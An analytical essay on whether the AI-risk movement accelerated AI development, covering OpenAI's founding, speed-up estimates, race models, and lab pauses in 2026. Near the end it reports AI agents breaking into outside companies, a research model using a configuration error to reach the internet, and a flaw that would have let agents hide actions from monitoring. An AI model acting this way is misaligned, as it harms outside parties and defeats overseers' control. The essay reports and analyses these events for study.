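Federal spending on the Genesis Mission does not match the language around it. FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* puts federal commitments to the programme at a little over $5 billion. Oliver's low estimate of all AI investment in 2023, $200 billion, is about forty times that. Both houses of Congress rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate committee has proposed about $468 million for the programme's work. The programme aims to speed up science in general, not to build AGI. The Pentagon office kept its existing programmes when it changed its name.

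Nor has the government taken AI away from the companies. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. In September six companies signed an accord with Trump on internal controls and audits. The law firm Arnold & Porter notes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the commitments are voluntary, though they could gradually shape what courts and regulators expect of a careful company. On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Bostrom made the term famous, but the order gives it the existing legal definition of AI and does not mention his fears.

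It is also doubtful that the movement gave Washington the idea of racing China on AI. In 2017 China announced a plan to lead the world in AI. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, urged the government to raise its spending on civilian AI research to $32 billion a year to stay ahead. One of its fifteen members, Jason Matheny, came from the movement, and Landau-Taylor names him as an example of the movement's rise in the security establishment. One commissioner is weak evidence of the movement's influence, and the others included executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, who had their own reasons to want more spending. Bessent's argument depends on Chinese competition, and he could make it even if nobody had ever worried about extinction.

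The movement is more closely connected with limits on the chips China can buy, which some of its members support to keep Western companies ahead. These controls slow one competitor and signal to it that a race is on. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened them again, extending them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said China was ordering few of the chips it could still legally buy because it was trying to build its own, and guessed it was many years behind. He was defending his own government's policy and gave no figures. If the controls have sped up the development of a Chinese chip industry, they may eventually backfire.

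In September the United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent said on television the next day that the two presidents had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He insisted that competition over AI would not affect the agreement.

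The agreement would extend a narrower 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It is known from one official's summary, with no published text and no way to check compliance. Campaigners against autonomous weapons had wanted something like it for years, so the AI-risk movement can claim at most part of the credit. The agreement covers how armies use AI and does not limit how fast either country develops the technology.

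## How much did these actions speed up AI, and was it harmful?

Members of the AI-risk movement introduced DeepMind to an early investor, supplied some of the ideas behind OpenAI and helped to build GPT-3. If other people would have done the same things at about the same time, none of this changed when AI arrived. An action is replaceable if its result would have happened without it, but this is a matter of degree because the substitute might have come later. If Google would have built a model like GPT-3 two years after OpenAI did, OpenAI brought that technology forward by two years.

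OpenAI is the best case to examine because its founding is the best documented and its products had the most visible effect. How much the movement sped up AI through OpenAI depends on whether the company would have existed without arguments about AI risk, and on how much later AI would have reached its present abilities without the company. People often answer one of these questions and assume they have answered both. But knowing that Altman had read Bostrom doesn't help establish how far behind Google was, and even if Google was years behind, Altman and Musk might have founded a laboratory anyway, out of ambition or dislike of Google.

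### An illustrative estimate in months

The AI risk movement's expected speed-up of AI through OpenAI is the chance that OpenAI would not have existed without AI-risk arguments, multiplied by how much later AI would have arrived without OpenAI. Nobody has measured either number. If, for illustration, the chance is 50% and the delay is 6 to 24 months, the expected speed-up is 3 to 12 months. That average combines an even chance that the movement had no effect through OpenAI with an even chance that it brought AI forward by 6 to 24 months.

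The founders' statements support a fairly high p, above all Altman's tweet about Yudkowsky and Musk's testimony about his quarrel with Page. But Altman's first proposal was to get ahead of Google, which someone could want without fearing extinction. Once Google and Facebook were bidding for DeepMind, a rich founder had ordinary commercial reasons to start an AI company. Musk may also have come to fear AI through sources outside the movement, so the chance that OpenAI depended on the movement is lower than the chance that it depended on any worries about AI. An even chance is a reasonable estimate from this evidence, but so are one in four, which would make the expected speed-up 1.5 to 6 months, and three in four, which would make it 4.5 to 18 months.

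Google's behaviour is the main evidence on d. After ChatGPT came out, Google managers declared a "code red" and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved teams onto AI, according to City AM's *Google boss Pichai admits OpenAI won the first round*. Google launched a test version of its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023 (Bove 2023, *The A.I. wars heat up as Google makes a major play*), about ten weeks after ChatGPT. Asked that April about adding a chatbot to Google's search engine, Pichai said "maybe timelines changed, given the moment in the industry" (Crouse 2023, *Google CEO says ChatGPT AI rival is coming*). In October 2025 he said that "in a different world" Google would probably have launched its chatbot a few months later, after fixing more of the product's problems (NDTV, *We were working on chatbot too*).

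Pichai has an interest in saying that Google was close. Even if he is right, he was describing a world without ChatGPT but with OpenAI's earlier work. By late 2022 Google's researchers had been able to study GPT-3 for more than two years, and it had already prompted Jeff Dean's unsuccessful proposal for a giant model. So "a few months" is a good estimate of how much ChatGPT sped up Google's product, but not of d.

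Estimates of d itself are much longer and come from forum debates, mostly among people with no inside knowledge. In 2023 one participant guessed that without OpenAI, something like ChatGPT would have arrived 3 to 7 years later, because few organisations could have bet on scaling up GPT-2 and on RLHF, and even fewer would have. Another accepted that the movement might have given AGI research a ten-year head start, but still expected a world without the movement to reach AGI less than four years after ours.

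The two guesses are compatible because of the growth of computing power. Demand from video games would have kept funding better graphics chips whatever happened at OpenAI. Each year more people could have afforded to train a very large model, and whoever succeeded could have scaled up quickly on the cheaper chips. A laboratory can therefore bring the start of a technology forward by many years but its later stages by far fewer. A figure for the speed-up is only meaningful for a particular stage, and the risk depends mainly on the last stage.

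Rivals' dependence on one another pushes d the other way. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese laboratories about 6 to 7 months behind American ones, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Followers copy proven methods, train on the leader's outputs, and hear ideas from its staff. On these figures, the visible gap is about half what it would be without that help. Google's distance behind OpenAI in 2022 likewise understates how long Google would have needed with nobody to follow, though the reasoning applies less strongly because Google was not short of chips and had invented the design that OpenAI used. The ChinaTalk figures are estimates from an article arguing that America could slow down without losing its lead.

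*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* includes estimates that ChatGPT sped up AI by only weeks. But Christiano and Oliver were estimating its effect in a world that already had GPT-3, so their figures do not contradict an estimate that OpenAI as a whole sped up AI by months or years.

A range of 6 to 24 months for d is reasonable for the arrival of AGI, but probably too low for the arrival of something like ChatGPT. Premise 1, that the movement's actions brought AI forward, is likely true to some extent. Speeding up AGI by several years would require a high p, a long d, and rivals who never caught up.

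### The case that the speed-up did harm

In a 2021 Twitter comment that people still quote, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that the net impact of the lives of everyone involved was their share in that harm "plus a rounding error". He meant the founders, but the same reasoning applies to people who helped less directly. If the launch did that much damage, then even a small contribution to it, such as a book or an introduction, could outweigh everything else the movement has done.

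Part of the harm is that safety researchers had less time to work, and their field had less time to grow, before powerful systems arrived. Christiano, who thinks OpenAI did not weigh this loss of time properly, has guessed that a year of acceleration lowers humanity's chance of survival by less than one percentage point. At that rate, the illustrative 3 to 12 months would lower it by at most 0.25 to 1 point. In a population of eight billion, even a tenth of a point is an expected eight million deaths. Yudkowsky would put the harm far higher, because he thinks the work that matters is slow and theoretical and that humanity will probably not finish it in time.

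Yudkowsky also blamed the launch for ending what he called a "nascent spirit of cooperation" among the people building AI. Agreeing on caution gets harder with each company that joins the field. On this view, OpenAI's early commitment to openness made things worse by encouraging researchers to think that withholding a result was selfish. Its published work on scaling then showed newcomers what to build.

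Hassabis's complaint about Musk and Hoffman is some evidence that cooperation was lost. But when LessWrong readers discussed Yudkowsky's remark, one asked what cooperation OpenAI was supposed to have destroyed, and nobody named an agreement or a joint project. Google and Facebook were already competing for researchers in 2015, and DeepMind's victory at the board game Go in 2016 would have excited rivals even without OpenAI. Another reader defended openness by comparing it to the inspections in nuclear arms treaties, arguing that companies can slow down if they know what their competitors are doing but have to hurry if they are guessing. The reply was that leading laboratories could share such information with each other without publishing it.

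The launch of OpenAI probably made cooperation harder, but how much harder depends on whether DeepMind would otherwise have kept its lead. The bidding of 2014 and 2015 suggests that DeepMind would have had serious rivals within a few years anyway. The loss of time is the stronger argument that the launch was harmful.

### Builders who know the risk

The usual reply is that somebody was going to build AGI anyway, and it is better if the builder is afraid of it. Scott Alexander made a version of this argument in the Astral Codex Ten essay that satirized the closeness of safety and capabilities work. He thought OpenAI's creation had probably started a race with DeepMind, but also that a campaign to shame AI companies would hurt the ones that could be shamed, which in 2022 meant DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and let companies like Facebook take the lead. He asked whether readers would prefer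 OpenAI to reach superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048, and stressed that he had made the dates up.

If a careful builder would finish only slightly before a careless one, its carefulness may be worth the lost time. If the choice is between AI in 2030 and AI in 2060, as Alexander also allowed, the extra thirty years of research would probably be worth more. The reply also depends on the careful builder staying careful while it competes. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protection. When OpenAI uses that clause, it is only as careful as its least careful serious rival.

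In Dario Amodei's version, Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and market pressure spreads them, which doesn't require Anthropic to be first. He calls this a "race to the top". He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei is a chief executive describing his own strategy, but others could check whether this happens, and his account fits what Karnofsky said about rivals copying precautions that burden them little.

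The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which pushes other companies to hurry towards superintelligence as well as to adopt its practices. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers even the industry's best practices woefully inadequate. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place, and that Amodei concedes this. This last point is a stronger objection to Anthropic releasing features ahead of its rivals than to its existence.

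### Gradual and sudden arrival

If hardware overhang is real, starting late on large models means they arrive all at once. Whether that justifies OpenAI's early start depends on what limits progress, as two deliberately oversimplified cases show.

If the date of AGI depends only on when computing gets cheap enough, OpenAI's work cannot change it. The work only makes GPT-3 and GPT-4 arrive earlier, which gives researchers something to study and the public some warning. If progress instead depends on a sequence of ideas, and computing is never the obstacle, OpenAI's work makes the whole sequence happen earlier, including AGI, and everyone has less time before it arrives.

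Suppose OpenAI brought capable language models forward by m months and AGI by n months. The time before AGI shrinks by n, but the period in which people can prepare by working with capable models changes by m − n, so it gets longer if m is larger than n. With m at 24 and n at 6, for example, the world loses 6 months before AGI but gains 18 months of preparation with real systems. If n is zero, the preparation period grows by the full m. If n equals m, the preparation period stays the same length but comes earlier, and the world loses m months of theoretical work.

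People also disagree about how much those earlier months were worth. One participant in the 2023 debates argued that most alignment research done before language models would have been a dead end, since much of it treated AI as something like a computer program pursuing a fixed goal. If so, losing those months did little harm. People who expect the decisive ideas to be theoretical would see a greater loss.

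Language models are also useful enough to attract money for the next step, which tends to raise n towards m. AI's growing part in AI research has the same effect, because when today's models help to build their successors, bringing them forward brings the successors forward too. In September 2026 OpenAI published an account of how it uses AI to speed up its own work, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. Even Christiano, who takes hardware overhang seriously, does not claim that the overhang made the acceleration good overall, because he thinks other harms were larger, including the lost time for the safety field to grow.

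*The counterfactual quiet AGI timeline* imagines the world without the movement. Nobody founds DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025 language models spread through back offices as a dull business tool, and few companies pay for human feedback. When companies finally discover scaling, they can train a model the size of GPT-4 for a few million dollars instead of a hundred million or more. By 2027 they have far stronger systems and deploy them internally at once, while outsiders think progress has stalled. The author says plainly that this is a story, not evidence. It illustrates that a world without the movement would lack the people worried about AI risk as well as the labs, so it could have had more time and used it worse. But the author chose how abruptly progress resumes, and could as easily have written a slower ending.

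The gradual-arrival argument therefore lowers the estimate of harm without removing it. It would turn a speed-up into a net benefit only if the movement had advanced early models by much more than it advanced AGI, and only if people made good use of the extra warning. *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023) judged OpenAI a net benefit on this ground, because it had released products that were useful but faulty enough to give the public something concrete to argue about. Critics replied that the public would have been alarmed whenever somebody released such a product, so OpenAI deserves little credit. But the timing matters, because public alarm helps more if it comes long before the dangerous systems do.

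### Credit and blame

In March 2026 a member of the capacity-building team at Coefficient Giving, the donor formerly called Open Philanthropy, published *The case for AI safety capacity building work*. Capacity building means drawing talented people into a field and supporting them. One reader replied that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic were all, loosely speaking, results of capacity building by people worried about extinction, and that if one counts them, this work "has probably been strongly net negative to date".

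Oliver Habryka, who had also disputed Christiano's account of RLHF, argued that anyone who blames the movement for everything that followed from it, including three companies, must also credit it with the good that followed. He listed its public record of having worried about AI early and for unselfish reasons, and its role as one of the few places people turn to when they want to know what to do about AI. He thought these might outweigh the acceleration, though he also found it "pretty plausible" that the net effect was negative. The post's author agreed with him. She also doubted that slower AI progress would have gained much useful time, and expected that people would have faced the same dangers with less understanding of them.

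Habryka is right that benefits and harms have to be counted by the same standard. But, as with Schmied's 60%, a favourable total would not show that the acceleration was harmless. The benefits are relevant to premise 2 only if the movement could not have had them without the acceleration. That is partly true of research on large models. It is not true of Bostrom's book, the campaigners or most of the training programmes, since people could have written, campaigned and taught without founding an AI company.

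The same action can have both good and bad effects. According to the Coefficient Giving post, somebody gave Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, the year Altman recommended it on his blog. Hobbhahn went on to found Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The book could not have been published for Hobbhahn without also being available to Altman.

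The evidence for the benefits of these actions is mostly self-reported. Coefficient Giving surveyed 329 people in or near the field in 2023 and asked each to name the four greatest influences on their careers. About 60% named a programme that its capacity-building team was funding. As a funder, Coefficient Giving has an interest in such results, and the survey reached only people who had stayed in the field or were likely to enter it. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth to the boom in language models, but argues that the field would have grown far less without deliberate effort. Coefficient Giving also funds 80,000 Hours.

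In *Best practices already exist*, the founder of the training programme ML4Good credits a decade of such work with creating competent government AI agencies. The founder also reports that 39 members of Congress had publicly discussed AGI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, and that the number doubles roughly every 5.5 months. That rate doesn't fit the counts for the whole period, because even one member in early 2023 would have grown to more than 150 by mid-2026. Growth from about five to 39 is three doublings in some forty months. The increase is real, though ChatGPT may have caused much of it.

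Capacity building could still be speeding up AI through the people it trains. A commenter on the Coefficient Giving post reported that about eight alumni of MATS, a programme for new safety researchers, work in safety for every one who works in capabilities. Because so few people work on safety, the commenter thought one added safety researcher might offset as many as a hundred added capabilities researchers, which would make the programme hugely beneficial. But the hundred is a guess by someone who calls MATS alumni "our alumni", which suggests a tie to the programme. It also assumes that work counted as safety does not itself advance capabilities, which the history of RLHF makes doubtful.

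Habryka thinks some capacity building is predictably very bad and some predictably very good, depending on whether it sends people to places that reward them for building more powerful AI or for helping others understand the situation. By that test, the careers advice that sent people to OpenAI counts as harmful, even if the movement as a whole does more good than harm.

### The calls and pauses of 2026

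Part of the case for having people who understand the risk build AI is the prediction that they will slow down, or get others to, when AI becomes dangerous. In 2026 many of them asked for the means to do so. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter that 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed in July, called on the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The letter did not ask for a slowdown itself, and it said that competitive pressure kept any one company or country from acting alone.

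According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had raised the need for pacing with White House officials. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause. Amodei followed in September with the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and published a sequel on 30 November.

The movement deserves some credit for this. Its arguments were common among the founders of two of these companies, and its researchers had proposals to offer. A week after the letter, members of the AI Futures Project published ideas for American regulation, which they called tentative, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). They had already written a longer plan for an international slowdown. By contrast, when Alexander asked AI policy specialists for their plan in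 2022, they told him that somebody else was working on it or that perhaps it was a secret.

It is less clear that the letter depended on risk-aware founders. Employees of Meta and Google signed it too, even though Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had dismissed warnings of catastrophe as irresponsible. Either the movement's ideas had spread beyond the companies it influenced, or people who work closely with such systems eventually get worried. If working with the systems was enough to cause worry, a similar letter would have appeared later without OpenAI, once AI systems reached the same level.

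The events of that summer suggest that much of the persuasion came from experience. Axios reports that Altman said that when OpenAI's agents broke into outside companies in July, it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training. OpenAI also held back its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was so good at hacking. In September a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models. That pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

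These pauses were real and expensive, but they were short, and the company used them to repair its own security. Together they add up to a month or two at one laboratory while its competitors carried on, compared with an illustrative speedup of 3 to 12 months for the whole field. A month of delay may be more useful now than it was in 2016, because there are more safety researchers and they have better systems to study. Even so, the pauses of 2026 fall far short of offsetting even the low end of that estimate, and the larger slowdown that the builders asked for has not happened. Pachocki said he hoped the industry would slow down while his own company was publicizing how AI sped up its research.

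Outside inspection is a better example of a benefit. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that test AI systems and their safeguards, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal controls, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. Redwood had taught machine learning to people the movement recruited, so this is the kind of benefit that defenders of capacity building have in mind. But the inspectors could not force OpenAI to do anything. According to 80,000 Hours, the people who ran the safety tests on Astra told OpenAI that they could not tell whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

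## Was the cause missing knowledge or incentives?

OpenAI released Astra despite its testers' doubts, so a lack of warnings cannot explain that decision. Premise 3 of the case for more strategic study rests on the assumption that the movement's earlier decisions were different because its members did not understand the consequences. If they did understand, or would have made the same decisions anyway, more research would not have stopped them.

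There are three rival diagnoses:

- Ignorance: the people who acted did not know that they would speed up AI or make it more dangerous.
- Motive: they knew, but had other reasons to go ahead, such as money, status, control of the technology or fear of a rival.
- Structure: the situation would have produced much the same result whatever anyone knew, because somebody less careful would have replaced anyone who held back.

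Three questions help separate missing knowledge from incentives. The first is whether the people who acted foresaw the danger. If it never occurred to them, ignorance is the obvious explanation. The second is whether anyone changed course when warned. People who acted out of ignorance should, provided they believe the warning. The third is whether a fully informed person who wanted only to lower the risk would have done the same in their position. If not, the people who went ahead lacked either that person's knowledge or that person's priorities. If so, the cause was the structure of the situation.

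It can be hard to tell whether missing knowledge or incentives caused the backfire. Someone may know an objection without knowing how strong it is, and someone who ignores a warning may have good reason to think it wrong. The cause may also differ between the people who spread the warnings, those who founded the laboratories and those who funded them.

### What the movement's leaders knew in 2013

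The main evidence on what the leaders foresaw is Landau-Taylor's recollection of questioning two of them in 2013. He recalls that both already knew the "arms race" objection to their awareness campaign, offered no answer to it, and didn't seem especially interested in the question. He also says nobody at the time treated his worry as new.

Documents confirm half of Landau-Taylor's account, that people at MIRI knew the objection. They knew it well enough to help model it mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a paper on AI races that came out in October 2013, the year he asked his question. MIRI announced on its website that Carl Shulman had contributed to the paper while he was a research fellow there. Only Landau-Taylor's word supports the other half, that the leaders had no answer to the objection. They may have had one and not bothered to give it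 to him.

### A race between teams that know the danger

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and each chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

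A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are n teams and none of them knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's win is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the cut gains it εse/µ on average. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case the cut makes its AI more likely to cause a disaster, for an average loss of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en). If µ is at least as large as en, every team takes full precautions.

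Armstrong and colleagues also solved the case where every team knows every team's capability. The most capable team then always wins, but it chooses less safety when its lead is smaller. If it leads the next team by Δ, it chooses s = Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. The table gives the results of their formulas when µ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Chance of disaster if no team knows any capability | Chance of disaster if every team knows all of them |
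|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |

More enmity and more information both raise the risk here. More teams usually do too, but extra teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams cut safety, and the winner of a large field is less likely to be weak. The risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a leader who can see a rival close behind has a reason to hurry.

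Every team in this model knows exactly how dangerous its own AI is, yet teams still cut safety when they care who wins. The model therefore illustrates the structural diagnosis without any ignorance of the danger. It does not rule out motive as a cause, though, because teams with no enmity toward each other take full precautions, however many are competing.

The paper takes the number of teams as fixed, but the same arithmetic applies to the choice OpenAI's founders faced in 2015. A team with no rivals takes full precautions, so the chance of disaster is zero. Suppose an equally matched newcomer is thinking of joining, with µ equal to 1 and enmity equal to 1 on both sides. If the newcomer stays out, the other team's success is worth nothing to it. If it joins, it has a 50% chance of winning, and its AI then has a 50% chance of working, so joining is worth 0.25. It therefore joins, and the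 chance of disaster rises from zero to 50%. With no enmity, it would gain nothing by joining.

Whether a fully informed founder would have acted differently depends on how bad they thought a DeepMind victory would be. Musk thought it would be very bad because of what he calls, in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In 2017 Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", which both men feared Hassabis might create. Their hostility to Hassabis may have been a mistake. He did want one careful project to build AGI, but Musk could only guess what he would do with it, and strategic research could hardly have revealed Hassabis's intentions.

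### What critics told OpenAI's founders

Scott Alexander published *Should AI Be Open?* six days after OpenAI's launch, and the Future of Life Institute republished it. He imagined a race between Dr Good, who tests an AI until confident in it, and Dr Amoral, who wants to finish first. Dr Amoral wins any fair race because testing takes time. People had hoped the best researchers would all join Dr Good. But if Dr Good publishes everything, Dr Amoral can download the plans and skip the tests, so the most careless person in the world sets the pace.

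Alexander's argument assumed that AI might go from feeble to superhuman very quickly and that controlling it would be hard. He agreed that OpenAI's plan made sense if progress was slow and control was easy. He also tried to explain why people who had read Bostrom would pursue it. He hoped they knew something he did not or, failing that, had made a simple error that they would correct. But he feared that competition had become so intense that everyone was sacrificing every other value to speed. People in the field had told him that the race was heating up, and he thought OpenAI looked like "an act of desperation".

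*Will OpenAI inadvertently create the problem it is trying to solve*, a blog post from 26 December 2015, also criticized the plan, comparing it to publishing instructions for nuclear bombs so that good people would have more bombs than bad people.

The founders read Alexander's essay. When a correspondent sent Musk the link on 2 January 2016, he forwarded it to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman. Sutskever replied within the hour, according to the *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. He summarized the argument accurately and agreed that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

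So the founders understood the warning and did not change course. Sutskever's reply also shows an obvious recruiting motive. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) explains that gifted young researchers like to publish because it builds their reputations, so any company that wants to hire them has a reason to be open, whether or not openness is good for the world.

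But Sutskever's reply was not unreasonable, since nobody could have built a superintelligence from what OpenAI published in 2016, and OpenAI did become less open later. He left out the other half of Alexander's worry, that one more laboratory would make everyone hurry, and the published emails contain no answer to it.

Bostrom thought the effect on the race was one of the most important considerations. Suppose the leading developer needs six more months to install and test a method of control after the rest of its AI is finished. It can take that time if it has a long lead, but if several rivals are just behind, one that skips this work may overtake it. The same applies if the safe version of an AI runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

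He also examined Musk's idea that many AIs would hold each other in check. He pointed out that open publication makes it more likely that those AIs are near copies of each other, so they may all have the same flaw. He added that competition among humans did little to protect the other hominid species.

Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work on the question, so the founders had no careful study of their main idea when they adopted it. This supports the view that they lacked knowledge. But Bostrom called his own conclusions tentative and left the direction of several effects open. He also observed that most groups probably think they are unusually altruistic and careful, whether or not they are. On the day OpenAI launched, Musk told the new team that they had "right on our side", and Altman reported that recruits were saying much the same.

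Informed people outside OpenAI disagreed about openness too. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. If so, Dr Amoral could not run the plans at home. Hibbard was more afraid of large secret projects. Krakovna reported in *Clopen AI* (2016) that people in AI safety were divided, and that many had good reason to fear concentrated power. The founders could therefore have dismissed Alexander's warning in good faith.

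In *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* (2017), Ben Hoffman, who had also criticized Open Philanthropy's grant, argued that DeepMind had been far enough ahead to stop and check its work, and that a credible competitor made DeepMind more dangerous, however dangerous it had been before. He had discussed OpenAI with many people in the AI-risk community. Several tried to construct the best case for it, but none would say they personally thought OpenAI as conceived was a good idea.

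If his report is right, most of the people he spoke to had the relevant knowledge, and the few who acted either did not share their view or did not ask them. He did not say how many people he asked or whether any worked at OpenAI, where its defenders would have been.

### What nobody knew

The critics were right about the direction of the effect, but they did not know how large it would be. Hoffman thought OpenAI and DeepMind were probably not working on anything highly relevant to superintelligence, in which case his complaint was that OpenAI would divert money and attention from alignment research. One of his readers, who had worked at a machine-learning start-up, wrote that the models of the time could barely handle simple language tasks, and that he and his colleagues could not imagine how such models would suddenly become a general intelligence.

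The founders knew little more. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they could not build AI because they lacked key ideas. He added that computers might also be too slow, "but we can't tell". By June 2017 he thought the key path to AGI was self-play, where AI systems improve by competing with each other in games and simulations. Brockman's plan of January 2018 still relied on it. Nobody in the emails up to then proposes training ever larger models on text, the method that changed the field. Nobody in 2015 could have said that it would work or how much it would cost.

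This is evidence that ignorance was the cause only if the missing facts would have made the founders more cautious. The emails suggest the opposite. When they learned in 2017 that computing power mattered far more than they had thought, they set out to raise more money and buy more hardware.

They did the same when told that their work might be helping their rival. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to lead AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk that OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google on its existing funding. He added that continuing to publish its research might make things worse, because Google could copy any advance for free. Musk forwarded the message, called it "exactly right" and concluded that OpenAI's only hope was to join Tesla and grow.

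Missing knowledge about safety might have mattered more. In the same week, Brockman wrote that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years, which it did not do. He also wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI would not destroy the world in a close race. If he meant that, knowing how long safety would take should have made him slow down. But in the same email he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool" and proposed custom hardware, a massive data centre and 900 staff by the end of 2020.

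Two of the founders did once change course after thinking harder. During the 2017 negotiations over who would control OpenAI, Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk and Altman that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. They said they had not seriously considered what success would mean because the idea seemed so hubristic. They then objected to terms that could have given Musk control of AGI.

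They confessed to both causes, saying that they had failed to think and that money had made it easier not to. Their confession is the best evidence in the emails that reflection can change what a founder does. Reflection changed their minds about who should control the laboratory, but not about how fast it should go.

The wider movement also changed its mind. Landau-Taylor says it openly supported recruitment by the laboratories from 2015, when their leaders spoke at its conferences, until 2022, when prominent members began to criticize the laboratories in public. He says that leading members now regret helping to launch them, though he does not name these members. This is consistent with people having known the objection but underestimated it until they saw the results. The RLHF researchers whom Oliver remembers warning may have underestimated the danger too.

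So premise 3 is partly true. Donors, advisers and researchers knew that they might speed up AI but had little idea by how much, and a good estimate might have changed some of their minds. The premise is much less true of OpenAI's founders, who kept responding to new information by trying to get ahead.

### The unilateralist's curse

A group of well-meaning people can do harm even if most of them judge correctly. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes several people who can each take an action that affects them all. Each cares only about the common good and relies on their own judgment. The paper shows that someone will take the action more often than is best, because one person who overrates it is enough.

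Suppose that founding a new AI laboratory would do harm, and that ten people are each able to found one. Each studies the question independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that a new laboratory would help. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one of them founds a laboratory is about 65%.

If research halved each person's chance of error to 5%, the chance of a harmful laboratory would only drop to about 40%. If the ten people agreed that nobody would act unless at least six were in favour, it would drop to about one in 7,000, even with no extra research. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Principle of Conformity" proposes a less strict rule of this kind, the principle of conformity, under which people give weight to what others in the same position have decided. Its benefit depends on people making their mistakes independently.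 When members of a movement read the same books, many will make the same mistake, and a vote will not correct it.

The unilateralist's curse needs no bad motives, only ignorance and a situation in which any one party can act alone. It fits Hoffman's report that the people he asked would not defend OpenAI. One of his commenters applied it directly, writing that anyone considering an action that could ruin something everybody shares should notice that nobody else has taken it and suspect that they are overrating it. The curse fits OpenAI imperfectly, because most people who did not found a laboratory never had the choice. Few people in 2015 could have promised a billion dollars to one. OpenAI's founders also had motives besides the common good.

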